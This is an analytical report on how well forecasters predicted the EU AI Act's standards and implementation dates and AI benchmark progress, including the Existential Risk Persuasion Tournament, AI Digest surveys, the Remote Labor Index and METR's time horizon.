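The first row comes from the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), which set a single deadline of 31 January 2025 for all ten subjects. In each of the first two rows, the first standard, EN 18286, took roughly 1.6 times as long as the plan allowed. Multiplying the official time by 1.6 would still have given too early a date for the other standards, which were still in development on 21 October 2026.

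The two-month deadline in the third row was hardly a forecast. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that the standards bodies had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. In April 2025 they had told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026, and no draft had yet reached the enquiry. The decision remains valid until 28 February 2027, a year and a half after its deadline, so the Commission probably didn't expect the deadline to hold. Unlike forecasters under a proper scoring rule, the Commission had no incentive to state what it believed, and a tight deadline let it keep pressure on the standards bodies.

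The committee's projection was more accurate. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) put the first mature drafts in the last quarter of 2025 and the first standards in the second half of 2026, and both dates were correct. The slides also listed the Commission's new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the deadline in the decision.

People close to the work were often too optimistic as well. In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation expected drafts to go to enquiry one after another over the summer (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025), but the first went in October. CEN-CENELEC then expected the risk-management standard "to follow soon" (*The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*), but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed it as under development after EN 18286 had come out.

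Delays accumulate partly because the steps must happen in order. The enquiry cannot start until the draft is ready, and it lasts about three months however good the draft is. Each review can also create more work. According to ETUC's December 2025 issue, the committee had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk-management draft. The Commission found so many shortcomings in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters began rewriting it comprehensively. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also blames the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered.

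A step can finish early even when the standard as a whole is late. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, almost six months before the due date in its stage record, but the standard was still more than 14 months behind the Commission's first deadline.

Standards on ten subjects share one deadline, which makes it even less likely that all will be on time. If each standard had an independent 80% chance of meeting the deadline, the chance of all ten meeting it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In practice the chances are linked, because the same experts and Commission reviewers work on several standards.

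In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to remove some steps from the process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and permission to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Three weeks into that quarter, EN 18286 was still the only one available, and its stage record shows that the national bodies held a final vote on it despite the permission to skip it.

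The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, is a second case. The *Summary of European Commission implementing decision of a standardisation request* gives 30 August 2026 as the due date for that law's general standards. Its first standard of any kind came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, so all the general standards were late. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate. Both deadlines were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the rate of missed deadlines.

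### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, the rules would apply only once standards and other support were available. Isabelle Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, called the resulting timeline "clunky and uncertain", because neither companies nor regulators would know the date in advance.

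The amendment had to take effect before 2 August 2026, or the high-risk rules would apply on that day with almost no standards in place. In late April, negotiators from Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) failed to agree on how to treat AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The compliance company Modulos reported that the negotiators cancelled the next morning's press conference and planned to meet again around 13 May.

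They reached a deal in time, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

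Under the final law's fixed dates, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that the delay was partly meant to let the standards be finished first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands. The State of AI Report had predicted a softer implementation of the Act, and a postponement fits that description better than a repeal would.

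Past experience would have been a poor guide to how long the amendment would take. The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment took just over eight. The amendment was narrower, but the approaching deadline probably also helped, because the high-risk rules would have applied if legislators had done nothing. CEN and CENELEC faced no comparable consequence when they missed their own deadline.

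It is unclear whether the new date of December 2027 will hold. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that enters the enquiry in December 2026 would be cited about when the rules begin to apply, leaving firms no time to use it. The Commission can also write "common specifications" where standards are missing, but Arendt gives no timeline for them.

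According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and referred developers to the code of practice. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in mid-2030.

### Publication and use by firms

In December 2023, long before EN 18286 was available, the worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC published a standard on a similar subject. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. ETUC explains that it does not cover all of the AI Act's requirements on quality management. The European Commission had also told the drafters not to base harmonised standards on international ones unless they were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. CEN and CENELEC therefore had reasons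 not to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, although a forecaster might reasonably have expected them to do so and save years of drafting.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had given the agency two years to produce it in a law enacted on 1 January 2021, so NIST was less than a month late. NIST is a single agency and could finish the framework without a vote by national bodies from across Europe. The framework is also voluntary and gives firms no presumption of legal compliance, so they had less reason to dispute its wording.

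The publication of a standard or framework is weak evidence that firms will use it. Independent auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, so a question writer could ask how many certificates will exist by a given date. NIST issues no certificates for its framework, so a question about its use would have to rely on surveys in which companies describe their own practices. A company that has only read the framework might report using it, as might one that has reorganised its work around it.

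Firms are under less pressure to adopt EN 18286 early because the high-risk rules will not apply before December 2027. But adopting it should take less work for firms that already follow ISO/IEC 42001. According to BSI's product page for the British edition, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), these firms can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. There seem to be no public forecasts of how many firms will adopt any of the three documents.

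### Is "whether" easier to forecast than "when"?

Public forecasts of the Act's dates are scarce too. In *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus users for the date of adoption. The 55 participants' last forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. But they could update their forecasts until the end, and Parliament had already approved the text in March.

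Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) asked whether the Official Journal would publish the Act before 25 May 2024. The question opened in December 2023, just after a political agreement on the text. Its 40 participants gave a final forecast of 16%. The Journal did not publish the Act until July, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.03.

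Earlier forecasts on this question must have been much worse. The site gives each participant a relative score, which is her Brier score minus the crowd's median, on the older, doubled scale. The best participant's relative score was −0.98. A Brier score can't be below zero, so the crowd's median must have averaged at least 0.98 while she was forecasting, or 0.49 on the modern scale. A constant forecast of 70% would have scored 0.49. The typical participant therefore expected publication by 25 May for much of that time, but it came seven weeks after that date.

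Another Metaculus question, from October 2023, had no tight deadline. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) was about rules for the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The 92 forecasters ended at 99%, and the answer was yes. The Brier score of 0.0001 again covers only the final forecast.

These results fit the claim that it is easier to forecast whether an event will happen than when. A 90% forecast that the EU would eventually adopt the Act, publish a code of practice, produce at least one standard and postpone the high-risk rules would have scored 0.01 on each. The same 90% on the official dates scored 0.49. But part of this gap comes from the wording of the questions. An event with no deadline has unlimited time to happen, so a forecaster who doubts it can never be proved right. Adding a deadline makes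 the question partly about timing.

Whether something will happen can also be hard to predict, particularly when it is a detail of a law. In November 2025, the Commission's proposal to tie the high-risk rules to the availability of standards looked central to the omnibus, but the final law set fixed dates. A forecaster who expected that proposal to become law would have been right that the EU would postpone the rules but wrong about the mechanism.

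All six missed dates in the first table were missed because of delays. Allowing an extra three months for each date would have raised the number met from four to six. Even an extra year would not have been enough for the ten subjects that needed standards or for the high-risk rules.

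## Benchmark forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Act often fell behind the EU's planned dates, but AI systems mostly reached high benchmark scores sooner than forecasters had predicted in 2021 and 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a useful record of the forecasters' errors because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. As the name suggests, the organisers also wanted to see whether participants could persuade each other. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Most of the 172 questions concern later decades,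 but 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The results below come from the organisers' own summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### What the forecasters expected of AI

Three of the resolved questions were about 2024 scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, without answer choices. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from high-school to postgraduate level. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and readers who only skim the passages will get many of the questions wrong. Participants also forecast the year in which an AI system would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal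 level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score achieved | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score achieved | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The IMO forecasts are the easiest to score. Treated as answers to the yes-or-no question "Will AI reach gold level by 2025?", the experts' forecasts have a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' have 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

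The other three figures are harder to interpret, because each is the probability of a range of scores and depends on how wide the range is. If there were five equally likely ranges, for example, a forecaster who knew nothing would give 20% to the correct one. For numerical questions, participants stated percentiles, such as a median and a score they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. For MATH, the AI experts' median was 80%, and the score they gave a 5% chance of being exceeded was 95%. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, so the experts had given a score that high only slightly more than a 5% chance. The 21.4% in the table would fit this if it refers to a range starting at around 90%.

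### Steinhardt's contest a year earlier

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in an earlier contest. The research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started the contest in August 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

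The forecast score on MATH was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Scores on a test of recognising actions in videos also rose somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system can classify images altered to fool it.

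Hypermind's interface may have contributed to the problem, because it sometimes limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. But he thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no limit on its shape. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

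The MATH result also depended on a single day. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the contestants' forecasts were for. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier.

Some groups did better in the second year. On 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had published the previous July. Metaculus forecasters also did well, but Hypermind forecasters again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU score. Their median was only 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

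Steinhardt also examined forecasts from the tournament's first stage, around July 2022. The superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage, so news of a result seems to have changed their minds more than the experts' arguments about existential threats did. The AI experts' first forecasts were higher, which Steinhardt thinks may be because they had already heard about Minerva.

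### Simple rules against human judgment

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts on all 38 questions with two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". On average, individual participants beat neither rule. The median forecast was more accurate than an individual's by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores. There was weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", but no evidence that they beat "the trend continues".

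The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. The reason trends are hard to beat on slow-moving quantities can be shown with a little algebra. Let e be the amount by which the outcome departs from the trend, and a the amount by which a forecaster adjusts the trend. Her expected squared error is

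E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] + E[a²] − 2E[ea]

The trend rule's error is E[e²] alone, so her adjustments help only if 2E[ea] is larger than E[a²]. If e and a both average zero and have a correlation of r, this means the standard deviation of her adjustments must be less than 2r times that of e. For example, if r is 0.3 and the trend is typically off by one point, adjustments typically larger than 0.6 points make her forecasts worse. The trend's errors are small for a slow-moving quantity, so almost any adjustment is too big, even if she knows something about the subject. The median forecast does better than individual forecasts because some of the individuals' mistaken adjustments cancel out.

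Such adjustments can make forecasts much less accurate, as happened on the climate questions. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, both much further off than a forecast of zero would have been.

MATH was different because its best score moved in jumps. The table compares three forecasts of that score with the predictions of the two rules. Here, the trend rule takes the gain over the 12 months before the forecast and adds it for each year ahead, up to a maximum score of 100%.

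| Date forecast | Forecasters' median | No change | Trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% (Hypermind) | 6.9% | about 7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 76.3% (Metaculus) | 50.3% | 94% | 69.6% |
| End of 2024 | 80% (tournament's AI experts) | 50.3% | 100% | 94.8% |

The forecasters missed by about 20 points on average, compared with 24 for the trend and 36 for "no change". This is weak evidence that human judgment beats the trend, because it comes from three forecasts of one benchmark and the Metaculus forecasters had the advantage of updating theirs during the year.

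The trend rule was also unstable, as its forecast for the end of 2024 would have gone from a score of about 7% on 29 June 2022 to 100% a day later. Before Minerva, a forecaster had no trend to extend in MATH's own history, but could have used other benchmarks as a reference class, as a commenter on Steinhardt's first report suggested. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release, almost the same increase as on MATH.

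For his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt also listed specific ways of improving the models and estimated how much each would add. He thought that together they could plausibly add 14 percentage points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data, but his total was still closer than the estimate from either simple rule.

### A bias against fast progress, or one surprise?

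These results can be read as evidence that forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets Steinhardt's contest this way and applies the conclusion to both superforecasters and AI experts. But the evidence about experts in the first year is thin, because Steinhardt had only informal conversations to draw on. When he and other experts registered numerical forecasts the next year, they did better than the generalists. He notes that experts who choose to register a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right.

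Alternatively, the benchmarks may have risen together for the same reasons, so that several misses amount to one surprise. Both records of June 2023, for instance, came from GPT-4, which set the MMLU record directly and the MATH record after OpenAI researchers trained it further on mathematics. The tournament's forecasts were also final by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who underestimated how much language models would improve after that was likely to forecast too low on all four AI questions.

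How strongly the four outcomes favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on how closely the outcomes are related. The experts gave the MATH outcome 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the IMO were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If any AI capable of IMO gold was bound to do well on the other three, those three results would add nothing to the IMO result, and the evidence would be only 3.7 to 1.

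The truth is probably in between. A set of n errors with an average correlation of ρ provides as much information about the average error as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. If the correlation is 0.5, which is only a guess, four benchmarks would count as 1.6 independent ones.

Other forecasts provide mixed evidence of a general bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in Metaculus forecasts about AI, although they did underestimate progress on benchmarks. Median forecasts of benchmarks for 2025 were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. *2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions about that year mostly overestimated AI progress, but people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters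 overestimated climate technology, so they were not biased against technological progress in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low can depend on the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, which was almost seven points too high. The OpenAI researchers had another method that scored about ten points higher, but it did not count because it used prohibited training data. If the rules had allowed it, the forecast would have been too low.

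Shared causes do not fully excuse the forecasters, because they had seen part of the surprise four months before the tournament ended, when Minerva showed that mathematics scores could rise very quickly. The superforecasters still gave IMO gold by 2025 only a 2.3% chance. The Metaculus forecast date for IMO gold had also barely moved after Minerva, as another commenter on Steinhardt's first report noted. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores two years in a row, the second time after a public warning. This suggests that some generalists were slow to learn from new results, whereas Metaculus forecasters adjusted within a year. At the July 2026 IMO, several AI systems got perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

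## Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, after several years of surprising benchmark results, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best scores on five AI benchmarks at the end of 2025. It also asked for forecasts of risk levels, revenue and public opinion. The table shows the median forecasts of the 421 participants, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
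|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores are 0 for the code each task starts with and 1 for human experts, and they can go above 1. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of "no change" would have missed by 30, so the median had a skill of about two-thirds against that baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters did only slightly better than the baseline, missing by 7 points when "no change" would have missed by 9.

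AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of forecasters. Almost three-quarters said they had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Such a group was unlikely to underestimate language models the way superforecasters did in 2022. But within the group, participants who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

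### Why some forecasts missed

The largest miss was on Cybench. Few participants explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two common reasons among those who did. Some argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers would invite scrutiny, but the companies did report them.

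The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, with a median of 88%. Participants reasoned that companies were competing on this benchmark specifically, and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the ceiling once they start to improve. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and is not sure why they failed. It notes that all the models it had ever run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the median forecast.

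*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the score even more. According to a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, the scenario put the score at 85% by the end of August 2025, when the record was about 75%. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, gave their names in the survey and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was fast, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

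The two near-perfect medians were partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered after, so the combined median was almost exactly right. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the eventual result came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 never scored above 18.7%.

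The RE-Bench result depended on which models were tested. It came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some participants forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks.

Participants could also give an 80% interval for each score. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81%. This looks like very good calibration, but fewer than four in ten participants gave a usable interval, and everyone was forecasting the same five results. If scores on just one benchmark had risen faster, the average could have been very different.

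### Fitting an S-curve

A forecaster can also leave the job to a formula. Scores on a benchmark usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. Statisticians describe this S-shape with the logistic function. If s is the score as a share of the maximum, then

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a + b·x

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, and turns the S-curve into a straight line. The variable x can be the date, the logarithm of a model's training compute, or a measure of its general capability. The forecaster converts past scores to log-odds and finds the values of a and b that fit best. She then estimates x for the future date, calculates the log-odds, and converts them back into a score. If the task has answer choices, she also has to use the score from guessing, instead of zero, as the curve's lower limit.

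Under this formula, the same error in log-odds equals more percentage points near the middle of the range than near the ends. An error of 1 moves a forecast of 50% to 73%, but a forecast of 90% only to 96%. The survey overshot on SWE-bench Verified by 7 percentage points and undershot on OSWorld by 13, but the errors were about the same in log-odds, at 0.55 and 0.57.

David Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute for models from eleven families, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. For individual tasks it was 18 points, though the predictions were still clearly better than chance.

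Averaging helps because tasks that improve earlier than expected offset tasks that improve later. The reduction in error to a third matches what we would expect from averaging nine tasks with independent errors. This helps with forecasting a broad index, but most public questions are about a single benchmark, where averaging may help less because the tasks tend to need similar skills and so may improve together.

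*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicts benchmark scores from Elo ratings, which measure how often people prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated the Elo rating of the best models over time, then converted it to a benchmark score using an S-curve fitted to the relationship between the two. They chose this method after testing six on the past scores of 38 models. It predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and models with only basic tools and prompting would score 54%.

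The actual score was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, a slightly smaller error than that of the survey's median. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their method did not account for the gains from letting models reason for longer before answering. Two very different methods thus produced forecasts that were too high by almost the same amount. The most likely reason is that both assumed the score would keep climbing smoothly towards 100%, although some of the benchmark's problems had faulty tests.

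A general measure of capability is easier to extrapolate than a single benchmark score, but converting the forecast back into a score on one benchmark adds error. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the index, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so anyone who predicted coding scores from the overall index would have picked the wrong leader.

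### The Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 41.3%

Extrapolation is hardest when scores are close to zero. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work in place of a professional's. The best system then succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

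Two scores from the months between can be used to test what a formula would have predicted. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark's July update, gives a record of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and then 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The first row below dates the Opus 4.6 score to February, when the model came out. Each forecast continues the change between two scores to November 2026, with the intervals rounded to whole months.

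| Scores used | Straight line | Constant growth rate | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October) and 4.17% (February) | 9% | 19% | 18% |
| 2.5% (October) and 16.1% (July) | 23% | 41% | 34% |

Using the February score, all three methods would have missed by more than 20 points. If Opus 4.6 was tested later than February, the forecasts would have been even lower. The benchmark has 240 projects, so 2.5% is six projects and 4.17% is ten. The trend was based on a difference of four projects, too few for a forecaster to tell whether the rate of progress was half or twice what it seemed.

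Knowing the July score would have helped the forecast a great deal. Assuming a constant growth rate gave almost exactly the right answer, but it would put the score above 100% by March 2027. The S-curve is a more sensible method, but its forecast was seven points too low.

Human forecasters did better than the formulas could have at the start of the year. AI Digest included the Remote Labor Index in its survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, and Manifold ran a market on the same question, *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*. By early February, when the record was at most 4.17%, the prices set by 20 traders implied a median score of about 30% for the end of 2026 and a 33% chance of a score of 40% or more. The traders presumably expected scores to rise quickly after a slow start, as they had on other benchmarks.

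Their measured accuracy depends on which score counts. The market's rules require an official result from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety, the two organisations behind the benchmark, but Anthropic published the 41.3% score itself. If no official result above July's 16.1% appeared, the market would resolve in the 10–20% range. The choice between these two scores affects measured accuracy more than the choice between any two methods in the table's second row.

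Part of the July jump came from changes to the test. The Center for AI Safety added a second AI agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for other models. Forecasters could not have predicted either change by extrapolating from earlier scores. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed the rest, it would have scored 14.6%.

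### METR's time horizon

A percentage score can't rise above 100%, so it stops being informative once models do well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without that limit, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's researchers first time people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimate the time where nobody has done the task. They run the model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds. Then they fit an S-curve of success against the logarithm of the human time t:

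probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half, and β describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. It had been doubling much faster since 2024, so forecasters for 2026 had to decide which trend to extrapolate. Even a small difference in doubling time changes a one-year forecast a lot.

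| Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| AI Futures Project, earlier estimate | 5.5 months | 4.5 times |
| Eli Lifland, early 2026 | 4.5 months | 6.3 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |
| Manifold, by early March 2026 | 3.9 months | 8.4 times |
| Pace reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

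Lifland and Kokotajlo explain their revised estimates in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Manifold figure is the median implied by prices in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a market with 63 traders. The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a report on METR's November update. By that measure, the market's forecast was close, and every forecast that relied on the long-run trend was far too low.

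Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025 and now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous record holder. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast was much too low and that the horizon would probably be over 100 hours by December.

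Faisal reports that the best models in November could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, progress was at the upper end of Cotra's January range, and at the reported pace the horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low, but her correction may have been too large. She had also doubted that METR's tasks could measure such long horizons.

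### How far to trust the time horizon

Cotra's doubt was reasonable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 12 and 50 hours would both have been consistent with the measurement. The interval was this wide because the model could already do most of the long tasks. It had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours.

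The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 to 131 days without any progress in AI. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

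The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that differs between short and long tasks would distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced one by using stronger experts on the harder tasks.

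Equal growth in METR's time horizon may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time with a flexible curve. On this curve, tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumed steady progress should have expected horizon growth to slow once models passed the easy range. It did not slow in 2026, which suggests that underlying progress had sped up.

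### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

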